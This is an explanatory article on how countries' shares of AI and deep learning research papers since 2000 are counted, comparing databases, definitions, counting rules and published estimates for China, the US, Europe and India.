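# National and regional shares of deep learning research papers since 2000

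## How is a country's share of AI papers counted?

A country's share of AI papers is the percentage of the world's research papers on artificial intelligence in a given period that come from authors at institutions in that country. Some researchers calculate this share for deep learning alone, the kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, but most published series cover AI as a whole.

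Governments and forecasters cite these shares because papers are public and list a date and an address. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, calls them a leading indicator, meaning an early sign of new research directions and national strengths. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) compiles them every year for its AI Index, a statistical report meant partly for policymakers. The web summary of the latest edition, *Research and Development* (2026), includes the headline "China leads in research".

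Published estimates of that lead differ considerably. China's share is 17.8% for 2024 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and nearly 36% for 2025 in Hung's series. Both figures come from the same database, and China did not double its share in a year, so most of the gap probably comes from choices the analysts made before counting.

### The list of papers

To calculate a country's share, analysts first need a list of papers. The repository arXiv holds preprints, papers that researchers post before or without peer review. Machine learning researchers use it heavily, but it contains only what authors choose to upload, and its records seldom list affiliations in a usable form, so analysts have to get them from other sources. Scopus and Web of Science are subscription databases whose owners select the journals and conference proceedings they index. Dimensions is also commercial but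 less selective. OpenAlex, which launched in 2022 as the successor to Microsoft Academic Graph, is free and gathers its records automatically. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, merges several sources into its own corpus.

In *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, Lovakov and Sterligov (2026) looked up 2,032 leading journals from all fields in OpenAlex and Scopus and found more items in OpenAlex for 81% of them. Some of the extra items were conference abstracts, book reviews and obituaries, so a longer list is not necessarily a better one. The two databases also date papers differently. OpenAlex generally uses the earliest publication year it has, often that of the online version, while Scopus uses the year of the printed issue. Stanford HAI dates a paper by its most recent version,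 according to the appendix to its *AI Index Report 2026*, so a preprint from 2022 that a conference publishes in 2023 is counted in 2023.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to use OpenAlex. For earlier editions, HAI bought data from other providers, who used different sources and definitions of AI, so a chart that combines older and newer editions mixes two different measurements.

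### What makes it an AI paper

The next choice is how to pick out the AI papers, and the main producers of these statistics do it in three different ways.

Stanford HAI starts with the papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science. A program then compares their titles and abstracts with a catalogue of about 15,000 research topics, 2,369 of them in AI. It looks for exact topic names, then for words with related meanings, and then removes stray matches and adds broader parent topics. HAI acknowledges that this method misses AI work outside computer science. For example, it can miss a paper on reading chest scans with a neural network if OpenAlex labels the paper as medicine.

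The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also uses OpenAlex for its AI observatory and selects papers by the database's own subject tags. According to its *OpenAlex Methodological note*, it counts a paper if it has the tag "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The OECD describes its results as conservative because this method leaves out computer vision and speech recognition papers that have neither tag.

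CSET trains models on arXiv's subject tags and applies the models to titles and abstracts from its whole corpus, according to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026). CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) says in the documentation for its *Research Almanac* that such models involve judgment calls and that users should treat the counts as estimates.

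There is no agreed definition of an AI paper. Hung cites a 2021 comparison by Liu and colleagues, who tried several search strategies on Web of Science and got collections of substantially different size and content. The choice of strategy affects shares as well as totals whenever countries specialise. If a country has a larger share of the world's computer vision papers than of its machine learning papers, a rule that excludes some computer vision papers will lower its overall share. Deep learning papers are even harder to isolate. Researchers at Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had to identify them from the text of arXiv abstracts.

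HAI and CSET also filter papers by language. HAI counts only English-language publications, and CSET counts only papers with an English title or abstract. CSET can count a Chinese-language article with an English abstract, but only if the journal is in its corpus, and many Chinese journals are not. ETO attributes this gap to Chinese policies that have made the data hard to obtain, and warns against drawing firm conclusions about China's total output. These series most likely understate how much China publishes.

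### Which country the paper belongs to

Analysts count papers by affiliation country, which is the country of the institution that an author lists on the paper, regardless of where the author was born. In ETO's example, a professor from Chicago moves from Texas to Tokyo. Her old papers count toward the American total and her new ones toward the Japanese total.

In practice, software has to work out the country from the address. According to *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026), OpenAlex first tries to match the address to an entry in a registry of research organisations and takes the country from there. If that fails, it looks up the text of the address as one would on a map. Stanford HAI adds that OpenAlex sometimes infers an affiliation from the author's other recent publications, which could place people who have just moved in the wrong country. Authors with posts in two countries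 are also hard to count, since the record may show both posts or only one.

Which country ranks first can also depend on whether China includes Hong Kong. HAI lists Hong Kong separately. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 had an author in the United States, 41 had one in mainland China and 15 had one in Hong Kong. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, presents the same ranking with Hong Kong included in China. A paper with authors in both Shenzhen and Hong Kong appears in both the mainland and Hong Kong figures, so adding 41 and 15 would count it twice. The combined number is between 41 and 56, and it exceeds the American 46 if fewer than ten papers have authors in both mainland China and Hong Kong.

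"Europe" is even less clearly defined. In the 2025 edition of the AI Index, Stanford HAI used the United Nations list of European countries, which includes Britain, Switzerland and Russia. The AI Index also has a chart by World Bank region, where "Europe and Central Asia" also includes Turkey and Kazakhstan. The share of AI publications in 2024 is 11.1% for the United Nations grouping and 13.5% for the World Bank one. Hung defines Europe as the 27 current members of the European Union, which excludes Britain even for the years when it was a member.

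### Whole, fractional and citation-weighted counting

Joint papers raise a different problem, which a small example makes clear. Suppose the world produced three AI papers in a year:

- Paper A has four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France, and 90 citations.
- Paper B has three authors in China and 6 citations.
- Paper C has one author in the United States and one in China, and 24 citations.

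Whole counting gives a country one full credit for each paper with at least one author from that country. China gets three credits, the United States two and France one. China therefore has half of the six credits, even though it took part in all three papers. HAI and CSET both count this way.

Fractional counting divides one credit per paper among the countries involved. If each author gets an equal part, the United States gets 4/6 from paper A and 1/2 from paper C, or 1.17 of the three papers. China gets 1/6 from paper A, 1 from paper B and 1/2 from paper C, or 1.67 papers, and France gets 1/6 from paper A. The OECD and Hung use this method. Another method divides each paper equally among its countries, regardless of how many authors each country has, which raises France's total and lowers the United States' total.

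Citation-weighted counting multiplies each paper's credit by the number of other papers that cite it. With author fractions, the United States gets 60 of paper A's 90 citations, and China and France get 15 each. China gets all 6 of paper B's citations, and paper C's two countries get 12 each. In total, the United States gets 72 of the 120 citations.

| Rule | China | United States | France |
|---|---|---|---|
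| Whole counting, share of credits | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Fractional counting by author | 55.6% | 38.9% | 5.6% |
| Fractional counting by country | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Author fractions weighted by citations | 27.5% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Whole credits weighted by citations | 37.0% | 35.2% | 27.8% |

Counting citations instead of papers changes which country leads, because paper A has three quarters of the citations and most of its authors work in the United States. The previous leader comes first again if every country with an author on a paper gets credit for all of that paper's citations. So a "citation share" also needs a stated counting rule, which press reports rarely give.

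Fractional counting, which Hung calls the gold standard, is better for measuring how much of the world's research a country contributed, though it assumes that all authors on a paper did equal work. Whole counting is better for measuring how many papers a country contributed to. Citations take years to build up, so the OECD divides a paper's citations by its age before grading it, and HAI warns that its list of the 100 most-cited papers can still change.

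### The unknown share in the AI Index

Country shares can depend heavily on papers with no recorded country. In Stanford HAI's latest figures, China has 17.8% of AI publications for 2024, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6%, the United States 7.3% and the rest of the world 17.1%. HAI lists the remaining 39.3% as "unknown" because OpenAlex had no affiliation country for those papers.

These numbers add up to 100, so the denominator must be the total number of credits. HAI uses whole counting, which gives China and the United States one credit each for a joint paper, so percentages of papers would add up to more than 100. The percentage of AI papers with an author in China is therefore somewhat higher than 17.8%.

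Leaving out the papers with no known country and dividing by the rest gives China about 29%, Europe 18%, and India and the United States about 12% each. This assumes that the omitted papers come from the various countries in the same proportions as the rest, and there are reasons to doubt that. When Lovakov and Sterligov checked German institutions in journals that Scopus and OpenAlex cover about equally, they found that the number of missing links between papers and institutions depended heavily on the publisher. OpenAlex had 26% fewer links than Scopus for the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, but slightly more than Scopus for the Association for Computing Machinery. Some publishers do not pass affiliations on to Crossref, the registry from which OpenAlex takes much of its data, so countries that favour different publishers will lose different numbers of papers.

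The unplaced papers also seem to differ in kind from the rest. In the 2025 edition they made up 20.7% of publications for 2023 but drew only 7.5% of citations, so on average they received about a third as many citations as other papers. Comparing HAI's publication shares with its citation shares can therefore mislead. China's published shares for 2023 were nearly equal, at 23.2% of publications and 22.6% of citations, but excluding the unplaced papers raises them to 29.2% and 24.4%.

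China's lead over the United States in 2024 probably holds despite the unplaced papers. The United States trails China by 17 percentage points among the placed papers, and to draw level it would have to lead by about 27 points among the unplaced ones, which is hard to believe. The order of India and the United States is less certain, because a difference of less than one point among the unplaced papers would reverse it.

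The unknown share matters even more for comparisons over time. Stanford HAI put China's share of AI publications at 23.2% for 2023, so the 17.8% for 2024 looks like a sharp fall.

| Area | 2023, as published | 2024, as published | 2023, unknown left out | 2024, unknown left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
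| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 17.1% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% | – | – |

Every region's share fell at once because the unknown category grew. Without that category, China's share is the same in both years. HAI thinks the jump in unknown papers likely reflects changes in metadata coverage. The OECD also reports a drop in OpenAlex data for 2024, which it attributes mostly to one-time processing changes and temporary interruptions in supply. China's true share may still have changed, because nobody knows where the unplaced papers came from. The two editions may also not be fully comparable. HAI reports that the American share fell by 3 points, but the published figures differ by only 1.9, so HAI may have recalculated its 2023 figures.

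The confusion also appears in the press. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) covers the 2026 edition but gives China 23.2% of publications, a 2023 figure from the previous edition, alongside 20.6% of citations, a 2024 figure. Its 69.7% for China's share of patents is also a year old; the 2026 edition gives 74.2%.

OpenAlex has since fixed much of the problem. Lovakov and Sterligov found that a new matching program, introduced in August and September 2026, restored the links for recent years almost to the level of earlier years, at least for German institutions in leading journals. They advise researchers to redo analyses that use older copies of the database. HAI published its 2026 edition in April, before the fix, so anyone who repeats its calculation today may well get different shares for 2024.

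Many older records also lack a country. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), which counts OpenAlex records in all fields, finds no country for 64% of records from 2000 and 61% from 2005. The OECD has affiliations for only about 51% of AI papers across all years. Coverage can be far better in selected groups of papers. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* reports 95% coverage for papers that link research funded by the US National Science Foundation to patents, compared with 70% for all papers linked to a patent. A national share for the early 2000s based on OpenAlex may therefore describe only a minority of the database's papers from those years.

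## What did deep learning papers on arXiv show in the 2010s?

In *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos of Nesta used arXiv preprints to count papers on deep learning alone. They wanted to know whether a new technology changes which countries and regions lead in research. They compared the years before and after 2012, when a landmark paper on image recognition drew wide attention to deep learning.

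### Finding and placing the papers

ArXiv held about 1.3 million papers at the time. The team took the roughly 134,000 in computer science or statistical machine learning and looked up their titles in Microsoft Academic Graph, the predecessor of OpenAlex. About 90% had a match, which supplied the publication date, number of citations and authors' institutions. The team then used each institution's coordinates from a register of research organisations to place it in a country and region. This produced about 240,000 pairs of a paper and an institution, so a paper with authors at several institutions probably counts several times.

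The team identified deep learning papers with CorEx, a topic model that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It produced 28 topics from the abstracts, and two of the topics contained terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning". Each word in a topic has a weight. A paper belongs to the topic if the weights of the topic's words that appear in its abstract add up to at least half the largest single weight, so one heavily weighted word can be enough.

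The result was about 15,000 deep learning papers, or 11% of the total. Requiring both topics instead of either one left 1,604. The team checked a random sample from each set, found the two sets similarly relevant and kept the larger one.

When Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2019) revised *Deep learning, deep change?*, they added that they had excluded papers by researchers at multinational companies because they could not reliably assign the companies to one place. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu and Huawei were among the most active deep learning institutions on arXiv, so the exclusion leaves a serious gap and probably lowers the American share.

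### Share and specialisation

For changes over time, the team used relative comparative advantage (RCA), which measures how far a country specialises in deep learning:

RCA = (country's deep learning papers ÷ all the country's papers) ÷ (world's deep learning papers ÷ all the world's papers)

"All papers" here means the computer science and machine learning papers in the dataset. An RCA above 1 means that deep learning makes up a larger share of the country's papers than of the world's. RCA also equals the country's share of deep learning papers divided by its share of all papers.

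A country's RCA can fall while its share of deep learning papers rises, as in this invented example:

| | All papers | Deep learning papers | Share of deep learning papers | RCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, before | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Country, before | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| World, after | 2,000 | 400 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Country, after | 300 | 48 | 12% | 0.8 |

The country published almost five times as many deep learning papers as before, and its share of all deep learning papers rose. Its revealed comparative advantage (RCA) fell because its share of other research rose proportionally more.

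### Countries

The United States had about a third of the deep learning papers and about a third of other papers, so it was not especially specialised in deep learning. China's share of deep learning papers was more than double its share of other papers.

Klinger and colleagues calculated RCA using only papers with more citations than the median for their year. China had the highest RCA of the larger countries, presumably 1.73, which is where the scale on their 2019 map ends. China's RCA had changed little since 2012, and they concluded that the country had built up its research capabilities before the boom. Singapore and South Korea became much more specialised after 2012, and Canada and the United States also moved up.

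Every European country in the chart except the United Kingdom and France became less specialised in deep learning, and France's RCA was low in both periods. In the 2019 version, the countries that declined were Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Austria, Sweden and Switzerland. Deep learning grew from 3% of the dataset before 2012 to 15% afterwards, so a country could quickly increase its output of deep learning papers and still fall behind the average.

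In an earlier blog post, Nesta looked at the most-cited quarter of papers in subjects where deep learning was common, such as computer vision. China's share of these papers more than doubled after 2012, while the shares of France, Italy, Spain, Israel and India dropped sharply. France lost share without becoming less specialised, which is possible if its share of all computer science papers on arXiv also fell.

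### Regions

North American regions dominated the regional ranking, with California first. Beijing and part of Singapore also ranked high, and Bavaria was the only EU region in the top ten.

That ranking depends heavily on where the regional boundaries lie. The team's map treats California as one region but splits London into boroughs, as the 2019 version points out. It also separates Paris from the neighbouring department of Yvelines. In a March 2019 press release, Nesta treated London as a single place and put it, along with Oxford and Cambridge, among the world's top 20 regions for highly cited deep learning papers.

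The most striking change was in Oxfordshire, where the RCA rose more than sevenfold after 2012. The highest regional RCA on the 2019 map is 2.68, so Oxfordshire's earlier RCA must have been below 0.4. Deep learning had therefore been unusually rare in its computer science research.

### Concentration after 2012

Economists often find that many places experiment in a new industry at first, then activity concentrates in fewer places once a standard design emerges. Klinger and colleagues looked for this pattern in papers from 2009 to 2017 with above-median citations. The top ten countries' share of deep learning papers dropped suddenly around 2012, then rose again. Countries' revealed comparative advantages (RCAs) varied widely in the early years and later moved closer together. Deep learning research was also more geographically concentrated than computer science as a whole throughout the period.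 Klinger and colleagues suggested that the opportunity for newcomers to enter the field might be ending.

The evidence for a full cycle is weaker than the evidence that deep learning was concentrated. Computer science papers on arXiv in general showed a similar dip and recovery, so the team acknowledged that the spread of arXiv could be part of the cause. Some of the early variation in RCA may also be chance. When 3% of papers are on deep learning, a country with 33 papers would be expected to have about one. Its RCA would be 0 if it had none and about 2 if it had two. At 15%, the same country would be expected to have about five, and one paper more or less would change its RCA much less.

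British deep learning research became more geographically concentrated during the 2010s. According to Nesta's press release, London, Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Surrey together produced less than 40% of it in 2010 and more than 60% by 2018.

### Why some regions specialised

The team also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates how several factors relate to an outcome, in this case a region's deep learning RCA after 2012. It covered the quarter of regions most active on arXiv, 451 in all. The main factors were the region's earlier RCA, its specialisation in related research and its concentration of related companies in the business directory CrunchBase. The model also included the region's total number of papers and whether it was in China.

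Regions with both related research and related companies tended to become more specialised in deep learning. The team attributes this to proximity, which makes it easier for researchers to collaborate with the businesses that use their work. But being in China had a far larger coefficient, between about 1.5 and 1.6 in every form of the model. The RCA values are in standard deviations, a measure of how much regions typically differ, so a Chinese region scored about one and a half standard deviations higher than a region elsewhere with the same values for the other factors.

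The model explains only about 15 to 17% of the variation between regions (an R-squared of 0.15 to 0.17), and most of that comes from China. In the 2019 version, the correlation between being in China and later RCA is 0.34, which by itself corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.12. Adding the combinations of research and companies raises R-squared by only about 0.02.

The average gap between Chinese regions and others is about seven times its standard error, so the low R-squared does not cast doubt on it. But the low R-squared does make the model of little use for predicting which regions will become centres of deep learning. It also means that missing factors, such as skills or funding, could explain why research and companies appeared to work well together. The China variable covers everything that Chinese regions have in common. Klinger and colleagues mention access to data and supportive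 policies as possible reasons for the gap, but the regression cannot test them.

### Could arXiv itself explain the result?

Chinese regions may also have had their own habits in using arXiv, as countries do, at least in other fields. *Is there any measurable benefit in publishing preprints* (2014) found that in one group of biology journals, Chinese authors posted fewer of their papers on arXiv than expected, while French and Japanese authors used it extensively.

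If Chinese computer scientists posted a smaller fraction of their papers to arXiv, equally across all subjects, China's share would be too low but its RCA would stay the same. The RCA is distorted only if researchers post deep learning papers at a different rate from other papers. Suppose researchers in a country write 1,000 papers, 100 of them on deep learning, and that deep learning makes up 10% of the world's papers on arXiv. The country's true RCA is 1. If its researchers post half of their deep learning papers but only a quarter of the rest, arXiv will have 275 papers from that country, 50 of them on deep learning. Its measured RCA will be 1.8, about as high as China's.

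Nobody has shown that this happened, but the team's checks do not rule it out. According to Nesta's press release, the number of deep learning papers grew much faster than arXiv as a whole. This shows that the boom was real, but not that every country posted in the same way. The team also ran its regression on other subjects and found a strong positive link with China mainly for deep learning and computer vision. China could be especially strong in computer vision, where much deep learning research takes place, or its researchers could post such work more often.

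The citation filter is also weak, because a median cut keeps about half of all papers. It removes little-cited work but doesn't isolate the best. A stricter cut changes the ranking. According to Nesta's press release, the United States and China published the most deep learning papers, and Britain came third with 7.5%, but the United States and Britain led among the most-cited quarter.

The later versions of the study use the same set of papers, so they are not independent checks. The 2019 version repeats the finding on European specialisation almost word for word. The final version, published in Scientometrics in 2021, still lists Bavaria as the only EU region in the top ten, but its abstract now mentions only China's rise, not the relative decline of several European countries. It is unclear why the European finding became less prominent. It is reasonable to accept the finding as a description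 of arXiv papers in the 2010s, but it does not prove that European deep learning research declined.

### A different ranking in Web of Science

A study of journals and conference proceedings dates China's rise much earlier. For *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier trained a language program on arXiv abstracts to find terms used in similar contexts to "deep learning". They then searched Web of Science for 30 of these terms and found 260,459 documents from 1990 to 2018, in all scientific fields.

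The table has the number of documents with at least one author in each area, followed by their percentage of all documents found for the period.

| Period | European Union (28 countries) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 6,205 (27%) | 764 (3%) | 5,123 (22%) |
| 2000–2009 | 24,047 (27%) | 20,560 (23%) | 13,665 (15%) |
| 2010–2018 | 28,358 (19%) | 39,852 (27%) | 17,320 (12%) |

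In 2000–2009, China already published more papers than any other single country, though fewer than the European Union as a bloc. Bianchini and colleagues found much the same patterns when they divided credit for joint papers.

These results differ from the arXiv results partly because the two teams counted different kinds of research. Bianchini and colleagues included any paper with the term "neural network", even if the network had only one hidden layer and was not deep in the usual sense. A search for "deep learning" alone found 15,085 documents, and adding "neural network" raised the total to 219,782. The team reports that its findings hold for a narrower set of papers with terms such as "deep neural". But researchers only began to popularise the name "deep learning" around 2006, so this check is of little use for most of the 2000s. China's lead in that decade is best understood as a lead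 in neural network research. Pelletier (2023), one of the three authors, later called the subject "neural network research" in a doctoral thesis.

The databases also cover different communities. About three quarters of the Web of Science documents from the 2000s were in technology, which includes engineering and automation as well as computer science. Many researchers in these fields had little reason to post on arXiv, which computer scientists were only starting to use widely.

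The United States also ranks lower in other counts of published papers than it does on arXiv. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), China had 28% of the AI papers in Scopus in 2018 and Europe had over 27%. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), East Asia and the Pacific has led in peer-reviewed AI publications since 2004, with North America third. The American lead on arXiv therefore seems to depend partly on who posts there.

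The two studies' findings on when China rose are easier to reconcile than their rankings suggest. Klinger and colleagues found that China's RCA was already high before 2012, which fits with the large body of Chinese neural network research that Bianchini and colleagues found for the 2000s. Most of that research was probably never on arXiv.

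## How have the shares of China, the United States and Europe changed since 2000?

The longest recent series covers AI as a whole, not deep learning alone. Hung took the OECD's selection of OpenAlex papers, counted them fractionally and got these percentages of the world's AI papers:

| Area | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9 | 18.3 | 28.7 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 35.9 |
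| EU (27 countries) | 29.5 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 12.4 |
| United States | 27.6 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| India | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| United Kingdom | 8.0 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

The combined American and EU share fell from 57.1% to 24.4%. The 2025 figures are provisional because OpenAlex may not yet have indexed all the papers from late that year. The figures for 2000 are weak because OpenAlex lists no country for well over half of its records from that time.

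### When China took the lead

China caught up with the United States between 2005 and 2006, then led until about 2016. The two countries were close for a few years, and China pulled away after 2020. *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, an analysis by Cady and Etzioni for the US-based Allen Institute for AI, also found that China passed the United States in 2006.

China's share of deep learning papers passed the EU's some time between 2005 and 2010, fell behind it by 2015 and was ahead again by 2020. Hung writes that China had overtaken both the EU and the United States by the mid-2000s, but in his table the EU was still four percentage points ahead of China in 2005.

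China's share rose unevenly between 2000 and 2025. It fell by almost 12 percentage points between 2010 and 2015. Hung's annual growth rates imply a share of about 29.4% in 2009, and China did not clearly pass that level until 2024. Cady and Etzioni also found that the surge in Chinese papers peaked in 2010, but their data came from OpenAlex's predecessor, so the two results are not independent. Chinese researchers may have published relatively less after 2010, or the database may have covered fewer of the places where they published.

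China's share rose from 23.7% in 2021 to 29.2% in 2022, the year OpenAlex replaced Microsoft Academic Graph. A change in how the database collected papers could account for some of the increase.

The American share fell by almost half between 2000 and 2010, partly recovered by 2020 and then fell again. Hung says it has declined consistently since 2020, but his growth rates imply that it rose by 7% in 2025, or a little under one percentage point. The EU's share stayed at 22–23% from 2005 to 2015, then fell by nearly half over the next decade.

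### Why the published figures do not form one line

Sources disagree partly because they treat papers with no known country differently. Hung's percentages exclude these papers. Excluding them from Stanford HAI's 2024 figures gives China about 29% and the United States 12%, compared with 33% and about 11% in Hung's series for that year. The remaining differences are small enough that they could come from different definitions of AI and different counting rules.

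Whole counting, which gives each country full credit for a joint paper, usually narrows China's lead. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, applied it to OpenAlex and found that China had roughly twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2025, while Hung found three times as many. Poleg also used a different subject label to select papers and counted only articles, so the treatment of joint papers does not fully explain the difference.

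Digital Science, the company behind the Dimensions database, found that China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, Britain and the EU combined (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*). In Hung's series, China is somewhat ahead of those three combined that year. The two sources agree well on China's position but count very different sets of papers. Digital Science found about 60,000 AI papers for 2024, while Stanford HAI found about 258,000 in computer science alone.

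In Hung's series, the combined share of the EU and Britain fell from 27.5% in 2015 to 15.1% in 2025. This series is a better guide to the trend than a comparison of figures from different sources, because it uses one method throughout. The 2018 edition of the AI Index gave Europe 28% of the AI papers in Scopus for 2017 and called it consistently the largest publisher, while Stanford HAI's OpenAlex figure for 2024 is 11.1%. These figures come from different databases and use different methods of finding AI papers. The 2024 total also includes papers of unknown origin, and without them Europe's share is 18%.

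### Europe's relative decline and India's rise

Europe's share has fallen because other regions' output grew faster. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory gives these figures for English-language AI articles from 2019–2024:

| Country | Growth in articles | Share of all articles | Share of highly cited articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 119% | 25% | 33% | 22.3 |
| United States | 35% | 14% | 24% | 33.9 |
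| India | 212% | 10% | 6% | 11.4 |
| United Kingdom | 48% | 4% | 8% | 34.2 |
| Germany | 43% | 4% | 5% | 27.1 |
| France | 11% | 2% | under 3% | 22.0 |

German researchers published 43% more AI articles in 2024 than in 2019. If the world total doubled over the same period, Germany's share still fell by more than a quarter. Growth varied within Europe, with Italy's output rising by 70% and France's by only 11%. Among the ten largest producers, only Japan, at 14%, had growth about as slow as France's.

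Hung cites a European Commission report that attributes Europe's position to weak links between research centres in different countries, which have separate regulations and funding systems. That could explain low output, but it is less clear how it would explain a fall that began around 2015, since the borders existed before then.

India's rise is large in every count, but its timing differs between sources. In Hung's series, most of it came between 2005 and 2015, and India gained only 1.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2025. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, Indian output has more than tripled since 2019. India's influence has grown less than its output. It has 10% of all articles but 6% of the highly cited ones, while Britain has 8% of the highly cited ones with less than half as many articles overall.

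### Highly cited papers

China's lead in highly cited papers is recent and depends on the version of the data. For 2017–2022, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* gave the United States 36% of highly cited AI articles, China 31% and Europe 19%. For 2019–2024, the same tracker has China ahead by 33% to 24%. In both periods, an article counts as highly cited if it is among the 10% with the most citations for its year.

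The two periods both include 2019 to 2022, so the 12-point drop in the American share is hard to explain by new research alone. If the share had stayed at 36% through 2022, and half of the later period's articles were from 2023 and 2024, the share in those two years would have to be only 12% to bring the average down to 24%.

Revised data probably explain part of the American decline. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the group reworked its method for matching authors to institutions in 2025, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, corrected others, and lowered some publication counts. The group also removed Web of Science from its sources, losing about 7% of its publications, but found that the loss was fairly even across regions. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures build on these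 changes. Recalculating 2017–2022 with the current data would show how much of the decline is real.

Stanford HAI, which counts all citations instead of highly cited papers, gives China 20.6% of AI citations for 2024, Europe 19.5% and the United States 12.6%. The US share was slightly higher in 2023, at 13.0%. Europe does much better in citations than in number of papers, partly because HAI's Europe grouping includes countries outside the EU. Digital Science, which uses a narrower set of papers, puts China's share of the world's citation attention at more than 40%, about twice HAI's figure.

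The United States still leads in HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, if Hong Kong is counted separately from mainland China:

| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The American number fell every year. Almost all of China's gain came in 2024, the year whose list is most likely to change. These counts suggest that the United States does better compared with China as the selection gets stricter. China has nearly twice as many articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's data and about 1.4 times as many highly cited ones, but fewer of the top 100.

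Hung goes further and concludes that China now leads in quality as well as quantity. He gives China about 48% of high-impact publications for 2025 and says that its papers have averaged more citations than American ones since about 2018. The Emerging Technology Observatory instead reports averages of 33.9 citations per American article and 22.3 per Chinese one for 2019–2024. Hung also reports an average of about 38 citations for Chinese papers from 2025, which is implausibly high for papers that were about a year old at most. His citation results deserve less weight than those on volume.

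### The Allen Institute's forecast

In 2019 Cady and Etzioni predicted that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited half of AI papers that year, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025. They ranked each year's papers by citations, worked out each country's share and extended the trend of the previous five years in a straight line. In 2018 the United States had 29% of the papers in the top 10% and China had 26.5%.

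Their method of assigning papers to countries was rough. For example, they counted any institution with a website ending in ".com" or ".edu" as American, even if it was a Chinese company, though they estimated that this affected few papers.

The forecast for the top half was probably about right. VentureBeat's *Annual index finds AI is industrializing but needs better metrics and testing* (2021) reported that China had overtaken the United States in total AI citations, which is a different measure but is consistent with the forecast.

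For the top 10% of papers by citations, the date when China overtook the United States depends on the data. In a brief on high-impact AI research, CSET counted only the top 5% and found that China's output rose from half the American level in 2010 to parity in 2019. About a quarter of each country's highly cited papers in 2019 were written jointly with the other, and these count for both. The Emerging Technology Observatory's original figures give the United States an average lead of five points over 2017–2022. This suggests a date later than 2020, because such a lead would be unlikely if the United States had fallen behind halfway through the period. The revised figures fit 2020 better.

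China may have taken the lead in the top 1% well before 2025. Shukla (2023) reported in *China publishes 1% more of most-cited scientific papers on AI than others* that Chinese papers outnumbered American ones by two to one in the top 1% of AI research in 2022. But the article appeared in January 2023, when papers from 2022 had few citations. Stanford HAI's top 100 papers are only about 0.04% of a year's output, so they can't show which country led in the top 1%.

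### How often countries cite themselves

Citation counts favour countries whose researchers mostly cite each other. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) measured this home bias across 20 fields of science, using about 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021.

A large country will cite itself often simply because it publishes many papers. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of citations that would come from home if researchers paid no attention to nationality:

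Home bias = share of a country's citations that come from that country − the country's share of the world's papers

Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China. This exceeded China's share of the world's papers by 42.3 percentage points, a gap known as home bias, which implies that China published about 15% of the world's papers over the period. American articles received 37.1% of their citations from the United States and had a home bias of 15.9 points, while India's home bias was 23.2 points. China's home bias was already 28.5 points for articles from 2000 and has grown since, while other countries' stayed fairly stable.

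After Qiu and colleagues corrected for home bias, China dropped from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. China's bias remained about as large when they allowed for distance and language. But they compared broad fields, and researchers in one country may cite each other because they work on the same narrow problem, so the correction could remove some deserved citations.

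The study does not give a corrected ranking for AI, and it leaves out conferences, where much AI research appears. A rough calculation suggests that China's home bias in AI is similar to its home bias in science as a whole. CSET found that highly cited Chinese AI papers get 35% of their citations from outside China, so 65% come from within China. If China publishes about 25% of AI papers, the home bias is around 40 percentage points. Correcting for this bias would reduce China's share of AI citations and could shrink or reverse its nine-point lead in highly cited papers.

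### Authors at NeurIPS

Conference papers provide a check that does not rely on citations, because reviewers choose the papers. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%.

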